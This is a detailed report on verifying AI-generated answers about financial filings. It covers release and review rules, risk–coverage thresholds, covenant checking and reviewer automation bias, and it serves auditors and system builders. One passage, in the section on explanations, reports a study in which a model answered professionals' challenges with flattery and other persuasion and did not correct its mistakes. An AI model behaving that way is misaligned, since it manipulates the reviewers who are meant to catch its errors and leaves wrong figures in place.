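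- the relevant passages, fetched again from the filing, with the company and period from the cover page
- whole tables, including headings, units and footnotes, instead of single rows
- the results of the code checks, labelled with the tag and period that the code used
- as little else as possible, because irrelevant text lowers accuracy

Each prompt should cover one claim and offer three verdicts: supported, contradicted and not decidable from the evidence. It should state that a refusal can be the correct answer, and that a table may leave out lines, so figures that do not add up to the total do not prove an error. If the model has to name the type of error, the prompt has to list every type. Chen and colleagues' first judge almost never used two of the nine labels, probably because its prompt did not offer them. For each verdict of supported or contradicted, the prompt should also require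 a word-for-word quotation that code can look for in the filing.

An answer might claim that Alder's margin rose "because the company cut costs", when management credits higher prices in the 10-K. A good reply would be "contradicted", with a quotation of management's sentence about prices. If the 10-K gave no reason for the rise, the reply should be "not decidable", even if cost cuts seem a likely explanation.

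## Deciding what to release, withhold or send to a person

A system that runs several checks on one answer needs a rule for combining their verdicts into a single decision, and a plan for handling the answers it flags.

### A strict rule or a weighted score

The strict rule, which FinVerify uses, is to release an answer only if every applicable check passes. The alternative is to give each check a weight, add up the weights of the checks that pass, and release the answer if the total is high enough.

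Suppose an answer gives Alder Pumps's 2025 operating margin as 15.6%, dividing operating income of $70 million by revenue of $450 million, but that revenue is from 2024. A passage search finds both numbers in the income statement, rerunning the division gives 15.6%, and an LLM judge approves the answer. Only the lookup of tagged data fails, because it gives 2025 revenue as $500 million. If the four checks are weighted equally, the answer scores 75%, so a threshold of 70% would release it.

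The three passes should not override the failed lookup. The search and the division cannot detect a wrong year, and the judge may have misread the column. A builder could give the lookup enough weight that its failure alone blocks release, but that would be the same as applying the strict rule to that check.

A weighted score also handles missing evidence badly. If Alder's filing had no revenue tag, the system could ignore the lookup and score the answer 100%, or count the lookup as a failure and score it 75%. The first option releases the answer without confirming its period. The second gives it the same score as a proven error. Abstaining separates a missing tag from a contradiction, so the system can search again only when the tag is missing. Zhao, Sun and Xu (2026) similarly argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Foundation Models* that one confidence score cannot show whether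 a system should fetch more evidence, recheck its reasoning or change its conclusion.

Under the strict rule, each added check can wrongly flag more correct answers. If five checks each wrongly flag 3% of correct answers, and do so independently, together they flag 14%. To reduce these false flags, the builder should let a check reject an answer only if it can prove a contradiction. Guan and colleagues treat a failure from a less certain test, such as a trained text-comparison model, as an abstention. The builder can also require confirmation of each part of the claim (company, item, period, unit and calculation) instead of a pass from every tool. For example, if the lookup finds no tag, a table cell with its column heading can still confirm the period.

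A score is more useful for ranking the answers that no check has contradicted. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model at the Singapore bank OCBC to combine 34 signals into a score for figures and text that AI had read from invoices and advertising orders. The signals included image quality, position on the page and agreement with a second AI model. The score separated right from wrong readings with an AUROC of at least 0.91, compared with 0.55 to 0.74 for the stated confidence of the AI model that read the documents.

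### How many flags are real errors

Suppose a system produces 1,000 answers, of which 8% are wrong. Its checker catches 80% of the wrong answers and flags 10% of the correct ones. (VeriFin rejected 9% of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct answers in its main test.) The second column repeats the calculation for a model that gets 2% of answers wrong.

| | 8% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
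| Correct answers flagged | 92 of 920 | 98 of 980 |
| Total flags | 156 | 114 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 41% | 14% |
| Answers released | 844 | 886 |
| Wrong answers released | 16 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

If $e$ is the share of answers that are wrong, $R$ the error recall and $F$ the share of correct answers flagged, the share of flags that are real errors is

$$\frac{eR}{eR + (1-e)F}.$$

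The better model makes a quarter as many errors, but the review queue shrinks by only 27% because most of the answers in it are now correct. To keep real errors at 41% of the queue, the check would have to flag only about 2.3% of correct answers, down from 10%. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. If recall fell to 50%, only 10 of 108 flagged answers would contain real errors.

A team that upgrades its answering model should also retune the checker. Otherwise its reviewers will spend most of their time approving correct answers.

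### Four things to do with a flagged answer

| Action | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The system can change something, such as a missing passage | A new wrong answer passes |
| Show with a warning | The question has two valid readings, or the reader can easily check the source | The reader ignores the warning |
| Withhold | The contradiction is certain, or nobody is available to review | The user loses some correct answers |
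| Send to review | A mistake would be costly and a person could settle the matter | It takes time, and reviewers also make mistakes |

A warning should name the problem so that a reader can check it in seconds. For example, it should say "The 10-K gives $500 million for 2025; $450 million is the 2024 figure" rather than just "low confidence."

Retrying looks cheap, but every attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for a system that retries until all its checks pass. If $s$ is the chance that an attempt passes, and $b$ the chance that it is wrong and passes anyway, the answer finally released is wrong with probability

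$$q = \frac{b}{s}.$$

In the 8% case, $b$ is 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016 and $s$ is 0.844, so $q$ is 1.9%. This error rate is the same as without retries, however many attempts the system makes.

The formula treats every attempt as equally likely to be wrong, but flagged questions tend to be the hard ones. Suppose the system retries all 156 flagged questions once. The model gets the same 64 wrong again, and the checker misses 20% of these new errors, so about 13 more wrong answers are released. If 90% of the 92 correct answers pass on the second attempt, the system has released 940 answers, of which 29 are wrong, and its error rate has risen from 1.9% to 3.1%.

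Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar limit on programming problems, where models retried until their code passed a set of tests. They gave one point for a correct program and deducted up to eight for a faulty one that passed. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models with a high penalty it could be zero. Retrying is hard to justify when the model gets no new information. Guided repair at least gives it the filed values.

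### When a review is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the chance that a flagged answer is wrong, $L$ the cost of releasing a wrong answer, $c$ the cost of a review and $d$ the chance that the reviewer catches an error. Releasing the answer costs $pL$ on average. Reviewing it costs $c + (1-d)pL$, assuming that the reviewer always approves correct answers and fixes the errors they catch. Review is therefore cheaper when

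$$p > \frac{c}{dL}.$$

Suppose a review costs $10, a released error costs $50 on average and the reviewer catches every error. Review is worthwhile if more than 20% of the flagged answers are wrong, so the queue with 41% real errors is worth reviewing but the one with 14% is not. If a released error costs $200, the cutoff falls to 5% and both queues are worth reviewing. If an error costs $50 but the reviewer catches only 80% of errors, the cutoff is 25%.

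Even if only 14% of flags are real errors overall, one group of them may be worth reviewing. The 114 flags might consist of 12 contradictions found by a lookup, 10 of them real errors, and 102 objections from an LLM judge, six of them real. If each error costs $50, a person should review the 12. The others each have about a 6% chance of being wrong, so releasing them with a warning costs less than reviewing them. Withholding an answer is best only if going without it costs the user less than either review or release with a warning.

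The rule is a version of one that Chow proposed in 1970, which withholds a prediction when its expected loss exceeds the loss from withholding it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the same kind of rule is also best for releasing as much as possible within an error limit, and for making as few errors as possible at a fixed release rate. In each case, the best policy is to withhold predictions whose expected loss is above a threshold.

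Reviewers' time is often the real limit. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) treats this limit as a cap on how many cases a system may hold back. At ten minutes each, the 156 flags take 26 hours to review, or 24 minutes per error found, while the 114 flags take 19 hours, or 71 minutes per error. If the team has only ten hours, it should start with the cases where a review saves the most per minute, so a questionable debt figure may come before a more likely mistake in a minor footnote.

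In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) measured how much a good ranking helps on the FinQA questions. One ranking used the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true. Another used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The table shows the share of all errors that a reviewer would reach when Qwen3-8B answers the questions.

| Share of answers reviewed | Random order | Model's own judgement | Probe |
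|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 22% | 27% |
| 20% | 20% | 37% | 45% |
| 30% | 30% | 50% | 58% |

When reviewers can check only 20% of the answers, using the probe to choose them finds more than twice as many errors as choosing at random. But Qwen got 30% of the questions wrong, so about 21% of the unreviewed answers would still be wrong, and they would not be safe to release.

Releasing the remaining answers whenever samples agreed would not have been safe either. For the three models tested, 15% to 23% of answers were wrong even when eight further samples all gave the same result. Probes need access to a model's internals, so a firm can use them only on models it runs itself. A probe trained on one set of financial questions did much worse on another. Wang tested only models with 8 to 9 billion parameters.

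### Thresholds and the risk–coverage curve

*Selective prediction* means answering only when a score is good enough. In this field, *coverage* means the release rate, not decision coverage. The error rate among released answers is called the *selective risk*, as in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026). A looser threshold releases more answers and usually more errors. A *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

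The table shows four points on an invented curve for 1,000 answers, 80 of them wrong.

| Minimum score | Released | Wrong | Selective risk | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.90 | 700 | 7 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 0.80 | 850 | 17 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 9.6% |

The curve makes comparisons between checkers fairer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods by their error rates at the same coverage, because a checker can always look more precise by releasing fewer answers. For example, FinVerify was more precise than the LLM judge on the 357 agent answers but released only about a third as many. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a comparison at equal coverage.

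If the error rate is above the allowed limit, some answers must be withheld, however good the score used to rank them. For example, if 8% of answers are wrong and at most 2% of released answers may be wrong, even a perfect ranking allows the release of at most 0.92 / 0.98 = 93.9% of all answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a more general result on the minimum share of answers that must be withheld.

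### Thresholds with a guarantee

Choosing a threshold directly from the curve is risky because the observed error rate may be low by chance. *Conformal* methods add a margin to allow for this. Someone first labels a *calibration set* of answers as right or wrong. For each threshold, the system then calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate among released answers, and it chooses the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method of this kind that works with any score.

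With a target of 2%, the system has to use the threshold of 0.90, which releases 700 answers, instead of 0.80, which releases 850. In the table, 2.0% of the answers released at 0.80 were wrong, which meets the target, but the upper bound on that error rate is 3.0%. Trying the thresholds from strictest to loosest and stopping at the first one whose upper bound exceeds the target keeps the chance of picking a threshold with a true error rate above 2% at 5% or less.

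The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, because a poor score only lowers the release rate. But it applies only to the average across released answers. If 10% of released answers concern Form 13F and 15% of those are wrong, while only 0.5% of the others are, the overall error rate is 1.95%, which meets the 2% target. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of question would prevent the average from hiding such errors, but would require many more labels. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1% takes at least 299 released answers with no mistakes.

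The guarantee also assumes that future answers resemble the calibration set. Zhao and colleagues list several ways this can fail in finance, including changes in disclosure practice, accounting standards and the mix of companies. Changing the answering model can also violate this assumption. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) set thresholds with claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to claims written by Qwen3-4B. The share of accurate output could fall below the guaranteed level, especially when that level was high. A firm should therefore recalibrate whenever it changes the model, the search system or the kind of question.

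### Tests on financial material

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, tested several release rules on 565 TAT-QA questions answered by Fin-R1, a small model trained for finance. The model got 25.7% of them wrong. With an error limit of 20%, their method released 49.9% of the answers, and 8.2% of those were wrong. Three standard conformal methods released nothing at limits of 5%, 10% or 15%.

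The score measured agreement among five samples, so it could take only a few values and could not rank one unanimous answer above another. An error limit of 20% is also far too high for figures that someone might use in a valuation.

Khosravi and Huo designed their method for a model that keeps changing, and it retests the thresholds after every answer. In tests on medical and mathematical questions arranged in 16 deliberately difficult orders, the method never exceeded its limit, but it released nothing in nine of them. Two of the three standard methods exceeded the limit in four cases and the third in seven. The new method also needs feedback on whether its answers were right, which in a live financial system would usually have to come from a reviewer.

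Jin and colleagues had more success with their combined score. At a 10% error limit, the OCBC system could approve 49% to 72% of the extracted fields without review, depending on the set of documents. With the reading model's own confidence as the score, it could approve at most 7%. At a 5% limit, the combined score let it approve 28% to 68%. Invoices repeat the same few layouts, which helps a system that partly judges a figure by its position on the page, so the results may not carry over to questions about filings.

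### Automatic release when two formulas agree

A system can also base the decision on a proof. Many loan agreements contain *covenants*, financial conditions the borrower must meet. Suppose Alder's lender allows debt of up to 1.25 times EBITDA. If Alder owes $100 million and has EBITDA of $90 million (operating income of $70 million plus depreciation of $20 million), the ratio is 1.11 and Alder complies. EBITDA could fall by 11%, or debt could rise by $12.5 million, before Alder broke the covenant.

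*FormaFin* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) uses a small language model to translate each covenant into a formula once. Z3, the solver that VeriFin uses, then applies the formula to each quarter's figures. A wrong formula would give wrong answers every quarter, so a second, separately trained model translates the same covenant. Z3 then looks for any combination of figures, date and conditions for which the two formulas give different results.

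If Z3 proves that the two formulas never disagree, the system uses one without review. Otherwise an analyst receives the covenant with a specific disagreement to settle, such as a date on which one formula applies a limit of 1.25 and the other still applies 1.50.

The two models provably agreed on 132 (92%) of 143 covenants from agreements filed with the SEC. FormaFin's answers were 98.4% accurate on those 132 and 38.4% accurate on the other 11, so disagreement was a very good signal for review.

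Both models began from the same first stage of training, so they can make the same mistake and agree on a wrong formula. Of the 132 formulas they agreed on, 19 differed from the reference formula in some situation, and 16 of those differed only on or before the date when a limit took effect. Models from different families agreed on fewer covenants (78–79%), but accuracy on those covenants rose to at least 99.9%. A lender can therefore choose a pairing that automates more covenants or one that makes fewer errors.

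Ordinary testing would have missed many of these faults. Across three training runs, 397 formulas gave the right answer in every test case, yet Z3 showed that 50 of them differed from the reference.

Hall and Eiers also used the formulas to check other models' answers to 2,527 covenant questions. The last two columns below follow from their reported rates.

| Answering model | Answers correct | Correct answers flagged | Flags per 1,000 answers | Share of flags that are real errors |
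|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.1% | 5.3% | 769 | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78.0% | 5.5% | 261 | 84% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.8% | 4.5% | 189 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97.0% | 5.7% | 84 | 34% |

The checker caught at least 95.6% of each model's errors, but two-thirds of its flags on the strongest model's answers were false. When it used only formulas on which two models agreed, it flagged at most 0.8% of correct answers. If Claude is as accurate on the covenants with those formulas as on the rest, more than three-quarters of the flags on its answers would mark real errors.

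The test was easier than a lender's real work. Hall and Eiers used invented figures for the borrowers and took the reference formulas from two language models rather than from lawyers or credit analysts. They kept only the covenants for which the two models' formulas agreed, which favoured simple covenants.

### Long reports

A report with many claims is much more likely to contain an error than a single answer. If each of $n$ claims has an independent chance $p$ of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

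$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 50 claims has a 39.5% chance of containing at least one error. Lowering that chance to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per claim.

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 1,440 memos that four AI agents wrote about 30 companies over 12 quarters. A program split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the company's filings, earnings releases and other official documents for the quarter. It marked a claim as refuted only if those documents contradicted it. The fourth column below applies the formula to each agent's averages.

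| Agent's model | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Memos with an error, if errors were independent | Memos with an error, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41.1% |

Fewer than 2% of claims were refuted, but around four memos in ten contained at least one refuted claim. The formula overstates how many memos contain errors because errors cluster in some memos, especially Codex's. Codex's flawed memos had three refuted claims on average, compared with about 1.5 for the other agents, and 25 of Codex's memos had six or more. One cause was that Codex often stated that a company had not disclosed a figure when it had, which accounts for 132 of its 402 refuted claims. In a memo about Home Depot, three sections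 listed the growth in comparable sales as undisclosed, although the earnings release gives it as 0.8%.

Human reviewers agreed with 188 of the 200 "refuted" labels they examined, so most of the counted errors are real. The number of missed errors is less certain, because Luo and colleagues describe an audit of the claims labelled "verified" but their paper still has placeholders for the results. Another 5% to 11% of claims could be neither confirmed nor refuted, including some about events after the quarter ended.

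Checking each claim greatly reduces the chance that a report contains an undetected error. If a report has 50 claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, a checker that catches 80% of errors lowers that chance from 39.5% to 9.5%. But if the checker also wrongly flags 10% of correct claims, it would raise about five flags per report, and withholding every flagged report would leave almost nothing to release. Even if it wrongly flags only 1% of correct claims, that rule would withhold 39.5% of error-free reports.

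The system should decide claim by claim what to release. It can remove a contradicted sentence, mark one it could not confirm, and send a reviewer only the passages in doubt, along with the evidence. It should withhold the whole report only if the conclusion depends on a flagged claim. For example, if a report recommends Alder because its margin rose, and the checker has rejected the claim about the margin, removing only that sentence would leave the recommendation unsupported.

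## What human reviewers need and where they fail

A reviewer who gets only an answer and a warning has to repeat the whole search. The checks have usually done most of that search, so the system should include what they found with the warning.

### A complete review case

An analyst asks for Alder Pumps's return on assets in 2025, the model answers 13.6%, and the checker abstains. The reviewer should see this:

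| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | What was Alder Pumps's return on assets in 2025? |
| Claim | Return on assets was 13.6% |
| Cited cells, in $ million | Income statement, net income: **45** (2025), 34 (2024). Balance sheet at 31 December, total assets: **330** (2025), 300 (2024) |
| Checks passed | Both inputs match the tagged data, and 45 / 330 = 13.6% |
| Check failed | Formula: the list of standard formulas has two definitions |
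| Competing value | 14.3%, which is 45 divided by average assets of 315 |
| Reason for abstention | Neither the question nor the filing says which definition to use |
| Decision needed | Year-end assets or average assets? |

The reviewer can settle this in a minute by asking the analyst or following the firm's usual definition, and might then release the answer as "13.6%, based on year-end assets". The case includes the 2024 column because models often copy a figure from the column next to the correct one, and a reviewer who sees only a single number cannot notice the error.

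In a trial of their checking program FinGround, Guo and colleagues found that analysts strongly preferred citations to a table cell, such as "Table 3, Row: Operating Income, Col: FY2024", over citations to a paragraph. Cell citations let them verify a figure in seconds instead of minutes. The feature they valued most was a statement of the exact conflict, such as "Source says $4.2B but answer says $4.8B".

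If the system has already rewritten the answer, reviewers should see the original wording too. Of 300 claims that FinGround rewrote, 4.1% contained a new error. In one, the original gave the improvement in operating margin as 3.2 percentage points and the rewritten version gave it as 1.2, but the correct figure was 1.1.

The answering model's own reasoning is less useful. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs evidence to inspect as well as an explanation, because a fluent explanation can contain unsupported claims. It also warns that the probability a model assigns to its words is not the probability that an accounting conclusion is right. A label such as "97% confident" would therefore mislead the reviewer if it were based on word probabilities.

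### Who should review which flag

Many flags need no accounting expertise, and some need a person who is not an accountant at all.

| Flag | Reviewer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong period, unit or column | Any analyst who can read a filing | The cell with its headings |
| Two possible definitions | The person who asked the question | The meaning they intended |
| Restated or adjusted figure | An accountant | The amended filing or the reconciliation table |
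| Suspected tagging error | Someone who knows XBRL | The tag's definition beside the printed row |
| Unsupported cause or description | An analyst who follows the company | Management's own wording |
| Evidence not found | The engineer who maintains the search | A repaired search and a new check |

The reviewer should not be the person who wants the answer released. US bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get something changed. The term appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). That guidance does not cover language models, but the three conditions suit the review of AI answers well. A junior analyst who spots a wrong figure an hour before a client meeting may have the expertise and independence but lack the standing to get it changed.

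For each decision, the system should store the original answer, the reason for the flag, the reviewer's verdict, any corrected value with its source cell, the time taken, and the versions of the models and the filing. The reviewer should also record whether the answer was wrong, the checker was wrong or the question was ambiguous. If the log records only "overridden", the last two can't be told apart, and they need different fixes. In the Alder case, the fix is to add the firm's definition of return on assets to the list of formulas, so that reviewers don't have to handle the same question again.

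Guo and colleagues log analysts' overrides and use them to retrain their model. This can teach the model the analysts' mistakes, so a second person should judge a sample of the cases without seeing the first analyst's verdict.

### Answers that no check flagged

A team that reviews only flagged answers will never find its false accepts. In the earlier example of a model that gets 8% of answers wrong, the checker released 844 answers, 16 of them wrong. A random sample of 100 released answers would contain about two errors on average, but it has a 13% chance of containing none, so one clean sample is weak evidence that the released answers are safe.

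*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, gives the rule of thumb that a team can stop reviewing a kind of task after roughly $3/q$ clean audits, where $q$ is the highest acceptable error rate. For a limit of 0.5%, that is 600 audits without an error.

Reviewers may give sampled answers less attention than flagged ones if the samples are marked, so it makes sense to put them in the ordinary queue unmarked. A team can also plant answers with known errors to measure how many its reviewers catch, though *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that planted errors can make detection look better than it is.

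### Trusting the check too much, or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when a reviewer changes a correct figure because the checker flagged it as wrong. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem that the tool did not flag.

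An experiment with auditors suggests that people question a tool less if somebody else built it. Some participants developed a data analysis to test for fraud and others inherited one, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*. The data contained a warning sign, and 54% of those who had built the analysis said more work was needed and went to their boss or to company management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it. The tool was not a language model, but nearly everyone who reviews flagged answers will use a checker that somebody else built.

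Auditors can also make the opposite mistake. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes an experiment in which experienced auditors discounted high-quality advice from specialists who used AI, and as a result became less sceptical and accepted more aggressive estimates from management. The researchers attribute this to the auditors' dislike of the idea that digital expertise might outrank their own. *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) describes research on a possible remedy, self-affirmation, which usually means reflecting on one's own values or strengths. Simply telling reviewers to distrust AI could make them more likely to discount good advice.

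People being audited may trust AI more than a human. In an experiment by the Wisconsin School of Business, financial managers decided how far to accept an auditor's valuation of a patent. Managers at companies that use AI ended up nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when an AI system had produced the evidence than when a person had, a difference of about $1 million. This suggests that clients will not reliably catch what a reviewer missed, although accepting the auditor's figure was not necessarily an error, since it could have been right.

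Studies of other professions found larger effects. In a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, reported in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, participants were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed that an AI system had given it. In an older experiment on mammograms, summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists read 40 cases, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The wrong suggestions cut inexperienced radiologists' share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20%. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their share still fell from about 82% to 46%.

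However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that many studies of automation bias used online workers who had no stake in the task and had reason to hurry. Four of the studies it covers found no automation bias, and all four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three others with experts and realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it than the rest. A finance team would therefore probably approve fewer errors than online workers do, but the mammogram results are a reason not to assume that expertise prevents automation bias. None of these experiments measured how many wrong figures a person would approve when reviewing answers about filings.

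Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes them useful. *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that endoscopists who had used an AI tool during colonoscopies found abnormalities less often once they had to work without it. An analyst who only confirms cells that a program has picked out could similarly lose practice at finding the right table, which someone must do when the program's search fails.

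### Effort, time and false alarms

Reviewers correct fewer errors when correcting takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they already viewed AI favourably. A review screen with an "approve" button and an empty correction form therefore favours approval. Approving and correcting should take about the same number of steps.

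How many errors reviewers expect can also affect how much they check. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with reviewers that appear to have been language models, not people, checking briefs for a client. When the prompt gave the drafter's error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, the reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When it gave the true rate, they looked something up in every review. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs in the first group and in none in the second. Based on the times given in the prompt, the understated rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work.

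A firm should be careful about telling its reviewers that a system is "99% accurate", particularly if the figure is an average over easy and hard questions, because the flagged answers in their queue are wrong far more than 1% of the time.

By contrast, false alarms can cause *alert fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because most turn out to be false. *Trusting the Tool* names false alarms as a common reason why people stop using an aid. In the earlier example of a model with a 2% error rate, about six of every seven flags were on correct answers, so a reviewer would learn that "approve" is usually right. Requiring a second look may not help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* warns that mandatory verification takes scarce time and can become a formality. A better first step is to remove the check that produces the most false flags.

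### When an explanation is only persuasion

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make reviewers more likely to trust wrong answers, but they reduce this over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the task alone. This would explain why FinGround's analysts liked cell citations so much. Someone who sees "net income, 2025: 45" beside the claim can check it at a glance, while a paragraph about why 45 is the appropriate figure gives them more to read without making the claim easier to check.

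Arguing with the answering model is even riskier. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery, and it did not correct itself. A reviewer who doubts an answer should check it against the filing instead of questioning the model.

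Another safeguard is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. For a question about a filing, the screen could show the question and the full table, then reveal the model's figure only after the reviewer picks a cell. Studies of this kind of *cognitive forcing* found that it reduced over-reliance on the AI. But it is slow, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* notes that compulsory checking can strengthen a person's attachment to an initial mistake. A team could reserve it for figures where an error would be expensive.

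### FinGround's four weeks with analysts

The trial of FinGround is the closest thing here to evidence from real reviewers of answers about filings. Over four weeks, 24 equity research and compliance analysts at one financial firm made 1,847 queries about 43 10-Ks and 10-Qs. Guo and colleagues report that 6.1% of FinGround's verdicts were false alarms, based on the analysts' corrections, and that its miss rate was 3.8%, based on 27 missed errors the analysts flagged.

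The 3.8% miss rate does not follow from those numbers, because the 27 errors are only 1.5% of 1,847 queries. For 27 errors to be 3.8%, the total would have to be about 710, a figure Guo and colleagues do not state. FinGround rewrites claims in about 38% of queries, which would be roughly 700 here, so they may have counted only those queries, but that is a guess.

Whatever the denominator, the count of 27 misses is a minimum, because the analysts reported the misses themselves and nobody independently counted the errors in the answers. If the tool made the analysts less careful, they would have noticed fewer of its misses, and the recorded miss rate would have fallen. Guo and colleagues also worry that trust in the program could reduce independent checking, and they recommend periodic spot-checks. They call the results qualitative signals from an uncontrolled pilot.

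They also report that alert fatigue was stable, based on analysts overriding 5.8% to 6.3% of verdicts each week with no trend. But four weeks is a short time for fatigue to develop, and a steady rate also fits analysts who never looked closely at the flags. In a later survey, 20 of the 24 rated the program at least 4 out of 5 for practical acceptability, which shows that they liked it but not that they caught more errors with it.

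Fifteen of the 43 filings had text-recognition errors, unusual formatting or both, and the reported miss rate on those was 5.2%, compared with 3.1% on the rest. Even if the denominator is unclear, it makes sense for reviewers to sample more answers from badly scanned documents. Guo and colleagues say that a person must verify every numerical claim where small errors matter, but that would use up much of the time that the program saves.

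### Surveys of errors that got out

In 2026, two software companies that sell products meant to prevent AI errors asked finance professionals whether such errors had escaped review. The surveys record what respondents knew or believed, not how many errors there were.

| | Workiva | Macabacus |
|---|---|---|
| What the sponsor sells | Financial reporting software | Tools for building and checking financial models and documents |
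| Who answered | 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 C-level executives | An unstated number of the company's 75,000 users |
| What they reported | Internal audits had detected AI errors that reached investors, other outside audiences or the board | They believe that an AI error reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past 12 months |
| Share | 26% of executives | 62% of respondents |

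The sample comes from Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), and the fullest wording of the finding comes from FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*. Lagonsin's *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds* (2026) instead reports that audits caught the mistakes before they reached anyone outside the company. Workiva's own release supports the reading that errors did reach external audiences. Either way, a company with one escaped error in ten thousand documents counts the same as one with hundreds.

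The headline of Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached* (2026) mentions only clients, but the 62% includes errors that reached only a decision-maker inside the firm. It also includes suspected errors, as the release reports that 46% thought an error had "probably" gone out without anyone catching it. If that means 46% of all respondents, only 16% gave a firmer yes. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, treats it as 46% of the 62%, which would leave about 33%. These two figures differ too much for either to be quoted as the share of firms with a known error.

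The surveys are more informative about how people view their own reviewing. In Workiva's survey, 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in AI output in an annual report without human review, compared with 76% of practitioners. In Macabacus's, 43% of analysts and associates said that AI had made them more confident in their work, compared with only 29% of the senior staff, who usually sign off what the junior staff produce. The questions differ, so the results do not conflict.

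Checking also takes a lot of time. Randall reports that 85% of Macabacus's respondents spend at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated models and content before they go to a client. Bramwell (2026), in *Fact-Checking AI is Taking Up More of CFOs' and Finance Teams' Time*, describes a survey by Datarails, another software company, in which the vast majority of finance chiefs said they do not trust AI to produce board-ready material.

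### What regulators require

US rules contain little that is specific to this task. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms, added generative AI as a new topic in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. Goodwin's *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI* (2026) lists practices the report describes, including testing for accuracy, logging prompts and outputs, tracking model versions and having people validate results. GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk* notes that the report creates no new rules, but that examiners will look at how firms manage AI. A firm that keeps the review records described above would have most of what examiners are likely to ask for.

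For a company that uses a model on its own filing, the certification by its chief executive and finance chief matters more, because both executives remain responsible for a wrong figure whether a person or a model drafted it.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the model risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011, but the new guidance leaves out most of the systems discussed here. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, and therefore the answering model and any LLM judge. The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software, which covers most of the code checks. A trained score that ranks answers for review might still fall under the guidance, because it applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. The guidance is not enforceable in itself, though regulators can still act on unsafe practices or violations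 of law. Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for the excluded tools. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the agencies plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI.

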